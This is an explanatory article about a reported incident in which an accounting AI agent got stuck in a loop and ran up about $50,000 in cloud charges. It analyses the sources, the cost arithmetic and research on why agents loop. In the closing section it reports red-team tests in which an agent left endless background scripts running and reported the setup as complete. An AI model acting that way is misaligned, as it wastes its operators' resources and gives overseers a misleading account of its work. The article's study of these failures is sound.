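# The runaway AI agent that ran up a $50,000 cloud bill

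## What happened, and how do we know?

In a September 2026 report on AI risk, Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, described an accounting agent that ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in less than an hour. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through software tools, reads the results and chooses again. This one got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive requests to computing services. The loop also disrupted business transactions in progress. No attacker was involved. Help Net Security published the totals on 16 September in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

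### Agents, calls and tokens

The model in an agent can only take in text and generate more text. It cannot open a database or correct an invoice by itself, so developers wrap it in an ordinary program and give it a list of tools, such as a database query or a function that puts dates into a standard form. When the model's output contains a request for one of these tools, known as a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is given next. This cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or something outside the agent ends the run.

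An API (application programming interface) defines how one program can request a service from another, and an API call is one such request. An agent's program makes an API call whenever it sends text to a model on another company's computers. A tool call can also trigger further API calls, for instance to a cloud database, and may produce none, one or a dozen. We therefore cannot tell from the figure of 15,000 API calls how many times the accounting agent repeated its cycle.

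Cloud companies charge for most of this by use. Some services charge per request, and others by the amount of data a query reads. Model providers usually charge for both input and output by the token, which is roughly three quarters of an English word. An agent's program tends to send the record of the run so far with each new step, so later steps cost more. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common security risks in software, has published an illustration of this. In the version in SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* (September 2026), a turn that costs about a tenth of a cent at the start of a session costs about 50 cents by turn 100.

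The customer gives the program a credential, and the provider meters what the program uses and bills the customer later, without anyone approving each purchase.

OWASP calls the general weakness "unbounded consumption", meaning that an application doesn't properly control the resources it uses. It rose from tenth place on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications to sixth on the 2026 list. SC Media also covered a simulation of one form of it by the data security company Forcepoint, whose researchers gave a research agent a doctored source that kept returning more subtopics to look into. The agent had no limit of its own and stopped only because the researchers had capped the demonstration at 500 tool calls. They had set the price at two cents per call, so the simulated bill was $10. By comparison, the accounting agent's calls averaged roughly $3 each.

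### The incident, step by step

Help Net Security covers the case in two sentences. Alfred Churchill, who runs a small company called Workloft Labs and operates a fleet of agents there, gives a longer account in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026). He says the agent ran at a global financial-services provider, which he does not name, and describes how the loop began.

The company had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. Reconciling accounts means comparing two records of the same money, such as the ledger and a bank statement, and finding out why they disagree. The causes are usually simple errors, such as a payment entered twice or a sum booked to the wrong month. The work is repetitive and involves many small judgements, so it makes sense that a firm would want an agent to do it.

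For this job the agent had direct read and write access to internal billing databases, so it could change records as well as look at them. Churchill argues that the task needed only read access and, at most, the ability to propose changes. That is his judgement about the design, not a reported finding, but it agrees with ordinary bookkeeping practice, where the person who prepares a correction is usually not the person who approves it.

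At some point the agent came upon a corrupted null value. In a database, null marks a field that holds nothing, which is different from a field that holds a zero. "Corrupted null" is a slightly odd phrase, since an empty field has no contents to damage. It could mean that a field that should have held a figure was empty, or that the field held a malformed stand-in for emptiness, like the word "null" stored as text. Churchill does not specify. Either way, software written for complete records would probably fail to process the record.

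The agent called a formatting tool to handle the record, and the tool failed. Formatting tools are typically small functions that put data into the shape the next step requires, and it is normal for them to return an error when they receive nothing to format. Bad records turn up in accounting systems every day, and a conventional program skips the record, logs the problem and leaves it for a person.

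The agent instead went into what Churchill calls an "unconstrained recursive reasoning loop" and Help Net Security calls a "runaway execution loop". It attempted one correction after another, and each attempt brought another burst of paid calls. To a programmer, a recursive procedure is one that calls itself, so the agent might have been starting new sub-tasks that each ran into the same bad record, which would have multiplied the calls. Or Churchill may be using the word loosely, and the agent was just repeating its usual cycle without making progress. It made 15,000 calls in an hour, or more than four a second, which hints at something busier than a single slow cycle. But this is an inference from two rounded numbers, and neither account describes how the calls were spread over the hour.

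The last part of the story, the disruption of live transactions, is the hardest to explain. Churchill connects it with the agent's write access, arguing that an agent that could only propose corrections would have wasted money without touching real records. That may well be right, but Help Net Security doesn't report how the disruption happened, and there are other possible causes. Thousands of queries can slow a database for everyone, even if they only read data. The agent might have used up a quota that it shared with the company's other systems. Someone might have revoked the agent's credentials in a hurry and cut off legitimate work that relied on them. These causes would require different fixes, and the first two would have disrupted transactions even if the agent could not change any records.

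Both accounts agree that there was no attacker. A billing chart alone may not establish this, because a loop and a theft can look much the same on it. Two months later, Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) described findings by Mandiant and its sister team, Google Threat Intelligence Group, on criminals who use stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in token costs. Such a theft also shows up as a sudden spike of expensive calls under a valid credential. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to look at where the calls came from and what was in them, which an incident-response firm is well placed to do. Churchill goes further and rules out prompt injection (text planted in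 the agent's inputs to change its behaviour) and several other kinds of tampering by name. He offers no separate evidence for this list, which looks like his own expansion of the statement that there was no attacker.

### Two retellings of one report

Some details in the story above are better supported than others. The table shows which accounts include each detail. Its last column refers to a methodology note at the end of Churchill's article, where he lists the facts he credits to the Google Cloud and Mandiant report.

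| Detail | Help Net Security | Churchill, main text | Churchill, methodology note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent in a runaway loop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than 15,000 high-cost API calls in under an hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| About $50,000 in charges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disrupted transactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global financial-services provider | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read and write access to billing databases | No | Yes | Yes |
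| Corrupted null value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Task of reconciling ledger anomalies | No | Yes | No |
| Failed formatting tool | No | Yes | No |

The first four rows are the best supported, since two writers took them from the same report and their figures match. But the match is evidence only that they copied the report accurately. Both accounts trace back to Mandiant, and neither writer reports having spoken to the company or seen its bill, so the two accounts count as one source.

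Churchill is the only source for the middle rows. He credits Mandiant's report in his note, but the only coverage of the incident he links to there is Help Net Security's article, which contains none of these details. He also promises that he has added "no company name, protagonist, or figure" to what others reported, but that does not quite rule out added causes.

Still, there is reason to think the details are Mandiant's own. In the other case studies in its September report, *AI risk and resilience* (2026), Mandiant withholds the client's name and gives a sector instead. One case concerns a "software-as-a-service (SaaS) provider" and another a "global healthcare organization". Churchill's "global financial-services provider" fits that pattern closely and would be a strange thing to invent. The null value is also too specific and mundane to be an embellishment.

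The failed formatting tool is the least supported detail in the table, because Churchill leaves it out of the list of facts he credits to Mandiant. He may only have shortened the list. But the usual moral of the story, that the agent hit an error and should have stopped, depends largely on this detail, which comes from one sentence in one retelling.

Churchill's article also contains a fair amount of argument. He concludes, partly from how he runs his own agents, that the accounting agent behaved as its builders had designed it to, and that the missing control was a spending ceiling that halts the agent. Help Net Security presents the case as an example of weak controls. Elsewhere in its article, it passes on Mandiant's general advice to collect data on agents' token use and API calls and to track what AI workloads cost, but it does not tie any particular remedy to the accounting agent.

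### Mandiant as a witness

Mandiant presents the September report as a synthesis of "frontline field observations" by its own staff and by Google Threat Intelligence Group. The report covers attackers' use of AI, offensive testing, securing AI systems, and defence. Its observations are testimony from people who work on incidents and have access that outsiders lack. They come with no sample or stated method of selection, so readers cannot use them to work out how often such incidents happen. Outsiders also cannot check a case whose subject is anonymous.

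Mandiant's role is clearer in the first case study than in the one about the accounting agent. Mandiant states that it investigated the first intrusion. An attacker had hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, the assistant recommended a poisoned software package, and a self-copying program then spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories. It is unclear from the retellings of the accounting agent incident whether Mandiant handled it as it happened, came across it later while assessing the client's systems, or heard about it from the client's staff. The totals would be much more reliable if Mandiant handled the incident as it happened than if it only heard about it from staff.

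Mandiant, Google's consulting arm, also has a commercial interest in AI risk. It offers to help companies use AI securely and to test their AI systems for weaknesses, and it features its AI risk report on the same web page as those services. The case studies in the September edition end with recommended controls, and the one about the poisoned package names a Google Cloud product as an example. In November 2026, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* promoted a security product that combines Google's Gemini model with, among other things, Mandiant's expertise.

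Mandiant also regularly tells the public cautionary stories about unnamed clients. In an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, Jurgen Kutscher, who heads Mandiant Consulting, described a financial company whose AI system exchanged unencrypted data with the user's browser. He then recommended that companies have testers attack their systems to check the defences, a service Mandiant provides. This suggests that Mandiant picks such stories because they are striking and encourage companies to buy its services, though not that the stories are false. The accounting agent is therefore probably an unusually bad case among those its consultants have seen.

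The commercial interest does not all run in one direction, however. Google Cloud rents out computing power and sells access to AI models, and it would like companies to deploy more agents. A story in which an agent burns through $50,000 of cloud services in an hour is poor advertising for that business. If Mandiant were inventing or inflating cases to suit its parent, this is not an obvious one to choose. (Whether the $50,000 was owed to Google or to one of its competitors is another thing the retellings leave out.)

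The figures are also roughly plausible. In the theft of model access described above, each call cost just under $2, against roughly $3 for the accounting agent. Both numbers come from the same organisation, so the match isn't evidence that it reported honestly, but it does show that calls at this price and speed appear in more than one of its cases. Forcepoint, which has no connection with the incident, also found in its own research that a badly configured automation or a long-running session can produce runaway costs without an attacker, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* (September 2026). It seems reasonable to accept that the incident took place about as described, and to treat $50,000 and 15,000 as round numbers from a single source.

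Mandiant published two reports titled *AI risk and resilience* in 2026. The first came out on 9 March and looks back on 2025. In it, Mandiant reports that most of its clients were either using other companies' models unmodified or building them into larger applications, while a smaller but growing group trained models and developed autonomous agents. Kutscher, introducing that edition for Google Cloud, wrote mainly about attackers who had begun to build language models into their malware. By September, Mandiant was describing companies that let autonomous systems, such as the accounting agent, make API calls and adjust live configurations.

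In the March edition, Mandiant still treated odd token use as a possible sign of an attack. It told security teams to watch for sudden spikes in the ratio of input tokens to output tokens, which may indicate prompt injection or an attempt to overload the system. The same edition discusses agents with too much power under the heading "Excessive Agency", but in its examples Mandiant's own testers had pushed the agent into doing something it should not have been able to do. Nobody pushed the agent in the accounting case, so a security team that followed the March advice might have seen the loop on its monitors and spent the first part of the hour looking for an intruder.

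### What the public accounts leave out

Some details, including the company's name, are missing as a courtesy to a client. Without the name, the story can't be confirmed, but the omission does little other harm.

Mandiant's September report covers roughly the preceding year, so the incident probably happened in that period, but neither retelling gives even a month. This omission is more awkward because AI model prices fall quickly and the models change every few months, so the same loop could have produced quite different bills at the start and end of that year.

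Neither account identifies the model that was choosing the agent's actions, so we cannot tell whether the behaviour was peculiar to an older or weaker model or would occur just as easily with a current one. It is also unclear what service the agent was calling. "High-cost API calls" might mean calls to an expensive AI model, in which case the bill was mostly for tokens. It might equally mean large queries against a cloud data warehouse, where the charge depends on how much data each query reads. The model's own fees could then have been a minor part of the bill. Most retellings of a "runaway AI agent" suggest the first explanation, but the published facts are consistent with both.

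We also don't know how the run ended. Churchill writes that the agent had made its 15,000 calls "by the time it was caught", which implies that somebody or something caught it, but he doesn't say who or how. An engineer may have noticed the cost, or staff may have noticed the stalled transactions first, traced them back to the agent, and found the bill only afterwards. TechRadar quotes Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh as saying that security teams rarely look at billing dashboards and finance departments rarely look at how agents work, so a company can easily have nobody who monitors both the bills and the agents. The agent may also have stopped without anyone intervening, because it hit a provider's quota or crashed the database it was working on.

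The accounts also don't describe the state of the ledger when the loop stopped. An agent with write access that attempts thousands of corrections may leave bad entries behind, and finding and reversing them could cost a financial company more than the cloud services did. Every attempt may instead have failed before it reached the database, leaving no bad entries, and the word "disrupted" is compatible with either outcome.

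The agent generated $50,000 in charges, but it is unknown whether the company paid that amount. The figure could come from an invoice, a cost dashboard that uses list prices, or a later estimate based on the number of calls. Large customers often negotiate discounts, so the actual bill may have been smaller, and the provider may also have waived part of it.

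## How can one agent spend $50,000 in under an hour?

A $50,000 bill for 15,000 calls averages about $3.33 a call. If the calls took an hour, the agent made roughly 4.2 calls a second and spent about $833 a minute. Help Net Security reports more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour, so the true call rate was at least a little higher.

The call rate doesn't fit easily with the usual picture of a stuck agent, because calls to AI models are slow. *GPT-6 Astra*, a listing from Vercel, which routes requests to AI models, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a delay of 3.4 seconds and a speed of 47 tokens a second. With that delay and speed, a 300-token answer (a little over 200 words) takes about ten seconds.

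The number of calls running at any moment is the rate at which they start multiplied by the time each one takes. At 4.2 calls a second and ten seconds a call, that is about 42 calls at once. An agent making one ten-second call at a time would complete only 360 in an hour, which would cost $1,200 at $3.33 each. To complete 15,000 calls in an hour one after another, it would have to finish each in under a quarter of a second. To produce the reported figures, the agent must have either run many calls in parallel or sent most of them to something much faster than a large AI model.

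### What $3.33 buys

Model providers quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input, output and cached input. Input is the text a program sends to the model. Output is the text the model generates, including any reasoning before its answer. Cached input is input the provider has processed recently and can reuse. OpenAI calculates the cost of a request by multiplying the number of tokens of each type by the rate for that type and adding the results. A setting that makes the model reason for longer can increase the number of tokens, but it doesn't change the rates.

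The table shows what $3.33 buys at the list prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's price list. Google Cloud's rates for Gemini 4 Argon took effect on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cached input, per million | Input tokens for $3.33 | Output tokens for $3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | 417,000 | 83,000 |
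| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.40 | 417,000 | 83,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | 833,000 | 167,000 |

A call of 417,000 tokens is more than 300,000 words long. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper at about 125,000, so each call would have had to include more than 160 web pages or more than three papers. The same price list gives an example of an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 70.5 cents. The accounting agent spent about 70,000 times that amount in an hour or less.

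If the money went on tokens, most of it probably went on input, because a model would take too long to write $3.33 worth of output per call. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for that model, which was on sale when Mandiant published its report. At that rate, $3.33 buys about 67,000 output tokens, which the model would need almost 24 minutes to write at 47 tokens a second. Nearly 6,000 such calls would have to run at once to keep up the reported pace. Claude Opus 5 is hardly faster, at about 53 tokens a second according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

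The incident happened before the prices in the table applied, and the agent may have used a more expensive model. Fable 5.1 cost $10 for input and $50 for output, a quarter more than its successor. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, costs $15 and $75, so $3.33 buys 222,000 input tokens. Anthropic's fast mode also doubles the price of Fable 5.2. Adjusting for higher prices like these might halve the estimated size of the average call, but it would still carry about 200,000 tokens to deal with what Churchill describes as one bad field in a ledger.

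### Why long runs cost more than proportionally

An agent's calls can become this large without anyone sending a large document, because the program usually resends the run's growing history with each call. *TokenCast* (2026), a study of how to forecast agents' costs, therefore treats the remaining cost of a run as depending on both how many calls remain and how long the inputs have become.

Suppose the starting prompt, with its instructions and tool descriptions, is b tokens long, and each turn adds d tokens of model output and tool results. The first turn sends b tokens, the second b + d, the third b + 2d, and so on. Over n turns, the program sends

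total input tokens = nb + dn(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the second grows roughly with the square of that number. A run that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens a turn for 100 turns has a first term of 1 million tokens and a second of 9.9 million, for a total of 10.9 million. At $8 per million, the input costs about $87, compared with $8 if the prompt had stayed at its original length. A 200-turn run uses 41.8 million tokens, nearly four times the total for twice as many turns.

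*Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for a conversation with no starting prompt. It compares this with a program that keeps every input to a fixed size, for example by summarising or dropping old material, so the total token count grows only in proportion to the number of turns. With a fixed 20,000 tokens a turn, the 100-turn run above would use 2 million tokens instead of 10.9 million.

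The cost per call also stops growing when the input reaches the most the model can accept. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), a paper on ways to exhaust the token budgets of AI-run scams, measured this in a task that made a model keep rewriting and criticising its own work. The run had used 6,976 tokens after five rounds and 1,333,546 after fifty. From the fifteenth round on, every call reached the model's limit of 32,768 tokens, so the total rose steadily instead of accelerating. Current Claude models accept about a million tokens, some thirty times as many, so the cost per call can climb much further.

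We can use the formula to work out how model calls alone could add up to the accounting agent's bill. With the same starting prompt and 2,000 tokens a turn, a run of about 408 turns costs about $1,360, or an average of $3.33 a call. Thirty-seven agents doing this side by side, each making a call about every nine seconds, would make roughly 15,100 calls in an hour and spend about $50,400. Nobody has reported that it happened this way, and the largest inputs would probably take longer than nine seconds to process. But the example involves only a few dozen copies of an agent that keeps its full history, and it doesn't depend on enormous documents or unusual prices.

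### Caching, retries and sub-agents

The example also assumes that the company paid the full input price for the whole history at every turn. Prompt caching is meant to prevent this. The provider temporarily stores the processed form of a prompt and charges much less for that part when a later request begins with the same text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes, a quarter more than for ordinary input, and 40 cents per million to read it back. In the 100-turn run, the program would store 208,000 tokens once each and read the other 10.7 million from the cache, which would cut the input bill from $87 to a little over $6. Reading the history from the cache costs a twentieth of the ordinary input price, but the total cost of reading it still grows with the square of the number of turns.

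A $3.33 call is hard to make when caching is working fully. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, and reading all of it from the cache costs 92 cents. A call that costs several times that must include hundreds of thousands of new tokens or generate a very long answer. If the accounting agent's bill was for tokens, caching was probably off or not working well, which would not be unusual. Anthropic requires developers to switch caching on, and the stored text expires after five minutes or an hour, depending on the setting. A program can also lose the discount by changing a line near the start of the prompt, such as the current time, because the text after the change no longer matches what the provider stored.

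Retrying a broken tool pushes the cost up. Google Cloud charges for a model request only if it succeeds, but in Churchill's account the failure was in a formatting tool. The model calls that asked for the tool would have worked normally, and the provider would have charged for them. Each failure would also have made later calls more expensive by lengthening the history sent with them, since Anthropic counts tool results as input and lists error messages among the things that use tokens.

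A large tool result can cost much more than an error message. Suppose the first query in a 100-turn run returns 125,000 tokens of ledger entries, about the length of Anthropic's example research paper. The program resends those entries 99 times. Without caching, this one query adds $99 to the cost of the run at $8 per million tokens, and with caching it adds about $6. An agent that repeatedly retrieves a whole table to look for one faulty field would add another block of about that size each time.

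The main agent can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and each has its own prompt and history. In *SensingAgents* (2026), researchers built a team of agents to recognise what people are doing from motion-sensor data. The team used 62,040 tokens per sample, about four times as many as a single agent, but accuracy rose from 50.5% to 79.5%.

More agents do not always use more tokens, though. *Your Token Is Gone* also tested a group of two workers, a supervisor and an auditor, which used 866,520 tokens in 200 calls, and a group of three equal agents, which used 304,447 in 150 calls. Both used fewer tokens than the single model that kept resending its own work. The group of three used the fewest because its agents passed along only a short objection each round, so their inputs hardly grew. For a bill that builds up in less than an hour, it may matter more that sub-agents can work at the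 same time, while a single agent has to wait for each answer before it can spend more.

### How many tokens agents normally use

The most detailed measurements come from software work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents running on eight models attempt 500 real programming problems, four times each. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, most of them input. A closer look at Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that reading old text from the cache was the largest cost at every stage, even though cached text is billed at a discount. Sudden jumps in cost came from steps that brought in new material, like opening a file or running tests.

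Token use varies widely, even when an agent repeats the same task. The most expensive problem took about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in the most extreme cases thirty times as much. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) had agents repeat each task ten times and found a typical gap of about 2.5 times in input tokens. That larger gap is consistent with the first result, since ten attempts will usually span a wider range than four.

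*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that clearer instructions reduce average token use but not the variation between identical runs. Token use rose by 29.7% when the researchers cut full task specifications down to plain descriptions of the problem. Agents also could not reliably estimate their token use in advance. When Bai and colleagues had them inspect a problem and predict how many tokens they would use, the correlation with actual use was at best 0.39 (where 1 would be a perfect match), and every model tended to guess too low.

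Extra spending often did not improve accuracy. Across the four runs at each problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also tended to use more tokens on the problems that none of them could solve than on those they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

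Reconciling a ledger may look more like data analysis than programming, and some data tasks use far fewer tokens. In *GABench* (2026), which tests how agents analyse networks of linked data, the model DeepSeek-V4-pro used about 32,000 to 106,000 input tokens per task, depending on the kind of machine-learning problem.

None of these measurements comes close to the accounting agent's bill. At $8 per million, $50,000 buys 6.25 billion input tokens, nearly 900 times the gap between the cheapest and most expensive programming problems. Even a run that costs thirty times the usual amount would fall far short. If the charges were for tokens, the agent must have done far more than make one unlucky attempt at a single task.

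### What the calls could have been

The simplest way to reach that scale is to run copies of the agent in parallel. A program might divide the ledger into batches and start a copy for each one. Forty-two at once is not many by current standards. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, or even more than a thousand. Cloud accounts can also handle far more traffic than this. Business Standard (2026) describes an intrusion, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which nearly 200,000 model requests went through a victim's account in two minutes before the service began to refuse them.

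A stolen-access case covered by Help Net Security is also a precedent for the combination of speed and price. The thief made about 17 model calls a second, and the whole bill was for tokens. But the thief was supplying a service that resells AI access to many subscribers, who would naturally make calls at the same time. For the accounting agent, we would have to explain why dozens of workers got stuck at once on a single bad record. Perhaps they all needed that record, or the formatting tool was broken for every record.

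A single agent could do it through nested calls. According to TechRadar, Forcepoint found that one simple request to an agent can lead to tens or hundreds of further operations. If every ten-second turn set off about 42 paid calls, one agent taking its turns in order would reach 15,000 calls in an hour. The calls could also have branched. If every failed attempt started two new ones, the total would pass 16,000 by the fourteenth generation. Churchill's word "recursive" fits this pattern, but at ten seconds a generation, the calls would reach that total in less than two and a half minutes, so something would have had to slow the loop for it to last most of an hour.

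The expensive calls may not have gone to a model at all. If they were queries to the billing databases that Churchill mentions, each could have searched years of records in seconds and cost dollars, without a prompt the length of several books. This is arguably the easiest way to reach $3.33 a call, but it requires a service that charges far more than ordinary tools do. OpenAI charges one cent for a web search and a quarter of a cent for a file search, before tokens, so 15,000 web searches would cost $150 in fees. The published accounts do not give enough detail to choose between database queries, parallel workers and nested calls, and the agent could have combined all three.

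Rounding in the reported figures explains little. If the true bill was between $45,000 and $55,000, the average cost per call for 15,000 calls was between $3.00 and $3.67. If the loop lasted half an hour instead of an hour, the call rate doubles, and about 83 ten-second calls must have been running at once. A loop that made one ten-second call at a time for an hour would fit only if the reported number of calls were about forty times too high.

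The average may be more misleading than the rounding. If 14,000 of the calls cost ten cents each, the other 1,000 would have to cost almost $49 each to reach $50,000. Help Net Security attributes the whole $50,000 to the agent's loop, but a cloud bill can include charges for more than calls. If the company's systems automatically rented extra servers or database capacity to handle the load, part of the bill would have paid for that, and the calls would have cost less than $3.33 on average.

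## Why would an agent keep trying instead of stopping?

In Churchill's account, the trouble began when a formatting tool failed on one record. A failed function stops many ordinary programs, but it usually doesn't stop an agent, because the program around the model returns the error message to the model to work with.

### The loop and its exits

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code for building agents. Simplified, the loop at the centre of them looks like this:

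```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + task
turns = 0
repeat:
    reply = model(history)          # paid call
    add reply to history
    if reply asks for no tool:
        return reply                # the model ends the run
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run the tool       # may trigger more paid calls
        add result to history       # an error message is a result too
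    turns = turns + 1
    if turns = limit:
        stop                        # the program ends the run
```

The model ends the run by replying without calling a tool. OpenAI's *Running agents* defines a final output as text of the expected type with no tool calls in it, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives much the same rule. The loop doesn't check whether the task is finished, so "I could not format this record" would end the run just as a report of success would, whether or not that report was true.

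The turn limit is ordinary code, so it works whatever the model writes, as long as the developer has set one. Anything else that stops the run has to come from outside the program, such as a provider's quota, a gateway that refuses further calls, or an engineer who kills the process.

Suppose the model calls a tool named format_record and the tool returns "error: expected a number, found null". The program adds that line to the history and calls the model again. The model might then call the same tool with a zero in the empty field. If that fails too, the history contains two errors, and the model's next reply might fetch the record again, try a blank string, or look up last month's figure. Each of these replies contains a tool call, so the loop continues.

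Developers usually want an agent to keep trying. In an example from Anthropic, an agent runs a program's tests, gets three failures, reads the relevant files, edits one and reruns the tests, which then pass. An agent that stopped at the first error could not have fixed the bug. Even refusing a tool call doesn't necessarily end the run. According to Anthropic, the model receives the refusal as a tool result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

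Anthropic's framework summarises older material when the history approaches the largest input the model accepts. Without this, a long run might end by itself once the history outgrew that limit. Summarising lets useful runs continue, but also useless ones. The summary may drop instructions from early in the run, so a rule such as "give up after three failures" could disappear if the developer wrote it only in the first prompt. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the framework sends with every request.

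### Fixed retries and improvised ones

Programmers have long had a standard way to deal with unreliable services. After each failure, the program waits longer before trying again, and it gives up after a set number of attempts. If the first delay is one second and each delay is twice the one before, the second attempt comes one second after the first, the third at three seconds and the fourth at seven. Even with no limit on attempts, the program would make only 12 in the first hour.

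Good retry code also separates temporary errors from permanent ones. Waiting helps when a server is busy, since it may respond in a few seconds, but retrying is pointless when a function can't handle a null value, because it will fail on the same value every time.

A developer can wrap each of an agent's tools in retry code of this kind, but the model can still request the tool again after the wrapper stops retrying. If the wrapper makes three attempts per request and the model makes 100 requests, the tool runs 300 times.

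Stopping an agent after, say, five identical tool calls catches a program stuck on one instruction, but it can easily miss a model that varies its attempts. The model might replace the null with a zero, then a blank, then "N/A", and then try the whole batch in a different order. No two of these calls match, although none gets closer to a usable record. Counting failures per record would work better, because that count goes up even when every attempt is different.

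Repetition alone is also a poor sign of trouble. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a 2026 paper on agents that carry out investigations, found repeated steps in 71% of the successful runs of one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and 59% of its failed runs. The paper suggests that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem. A detector that ended every run with a repeated step would have stopped most of that model's successful runs.

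### What research on looping has found

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven systems in which several agents work together. Human experts studied about 150 of the records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. An AI model then labelled the full collection. In a test, it agreed with the experts on 94% of labels.

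Repeating steps was the most common kind of failure, at 15.7%. Not recognising that a task was complete made up 12.4%, twice the figure for stopping too early (6.2%). The percentages for all 14 kinds add up to 100, so they are best read as shares of the failures found rather than of all runs. The models were mostly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, and newer ones may well have a different mix of failures.

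The OpenManus and HyperAgent systems tended to repeat steps, while AppWorld often stopped too soon, possibly because it had no predefined workflow to show when a task was over. An agent's tendency to loop therefore depends partly on the software around the model.

Models can get stuck without any tools or other agents, though. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave 60 problems from an American school mathematics contest to publicly downloadable reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. They sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. The researchers counted an answer as looping if it contained the same string of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times.

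Every model tested looped at low temperature, and smaller models looped more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Another small model, trained to imitate a larger one's answers, looped in 30% of cases, while the larger one looped in 4%. The small model looped 51% of the time on the hardest third of the problems and 13% of the time on the easiest third.

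Pipis and colleagues explain part of this with probability. If training examples take a productive step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time, a model that cannot tell which of five possible steps is the productive one splits the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and becomes the most likely single choice. At temperature zero, the model then restates the fact every time, although its training examples mostly moved forward. In general, if the easy action has probability p and the model cannot distinguish between n harder ones, each harder action gets (1 − p)/n. The easy action is the most likely choice whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which means three or more harder actions when p = 0.3.

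This applies to the accounting agent only by analogy. Trying another format is easy and familiar, while working out that the record is beyond repair and that a bookkeeper should see it is harder. But the experiment used mathematics problems, and an agent gets new text from its tools on every turn, which may stop it from repeating the same approach.

The paper also describes loops in which a model does move forward but repeats the same mistake. In one example, a model makes an error while checking whether numbers are divisible by 11, reaches a contradiction, starts again and makes the same error. This looks more like the accounting case as Churchill tells it. The researchers also found that the longer a repetition goes on, the more confident a model becomes in continuing it. They studied repetition within a single answer, but something similar could happen across an agent's turns, because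 its program keeps sending the record of earlier failures back to the model.

Raising the temperature reduced looping, but small models still wrote much longer answers than necessary. Larger models do better, and today's leading models are far stronger than the ones in this experiment. But Pipis and colleagues suspect that models of any size may loop if a problem is hard enough.

### Two agents that talked for nine days

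For the study *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave on a private server. The agents had email accounts, chat access and the ability to run commands. One set of tests tried to draw two of them, Ash and Flux, into endless loops. Both agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5.

In the first test, a researcher had Ash check its files until nothing changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. In the second, each check altered the file Ash was checking, so the task could never finish. Ash passed the work to two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources among the problems, but left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

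The long loop came from the fourth test. A researcher instructed each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents were still exchanging messages at least nine days later and had used about 60,000 tokens. If that count covers all the text the provider would bill for, the conversation would have cost at most $2.40 at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price for output, which is less than the average price of one call by the accounting agent. A loop can run for days and cost very little, so the accounting agent's failure to stop explains only part of its bill.

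The nine-day conversation is also hard to call bad judgement, since the agents were following instructions and nobody had told them when to finish. In a third test, Ash and Flux were comparing notes when Flux mistook its own earlier messages for a twin's and began posting its source code for comparison. After about six minutes, it sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation without help.

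The researchers had designed these tests after an apparent runaway conversation alarmed the agents' owner, who shut down one of the agents. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages. People who study agents can misread a loop on their own server, so a short account of a loop at an unnamed company deserves some caution.

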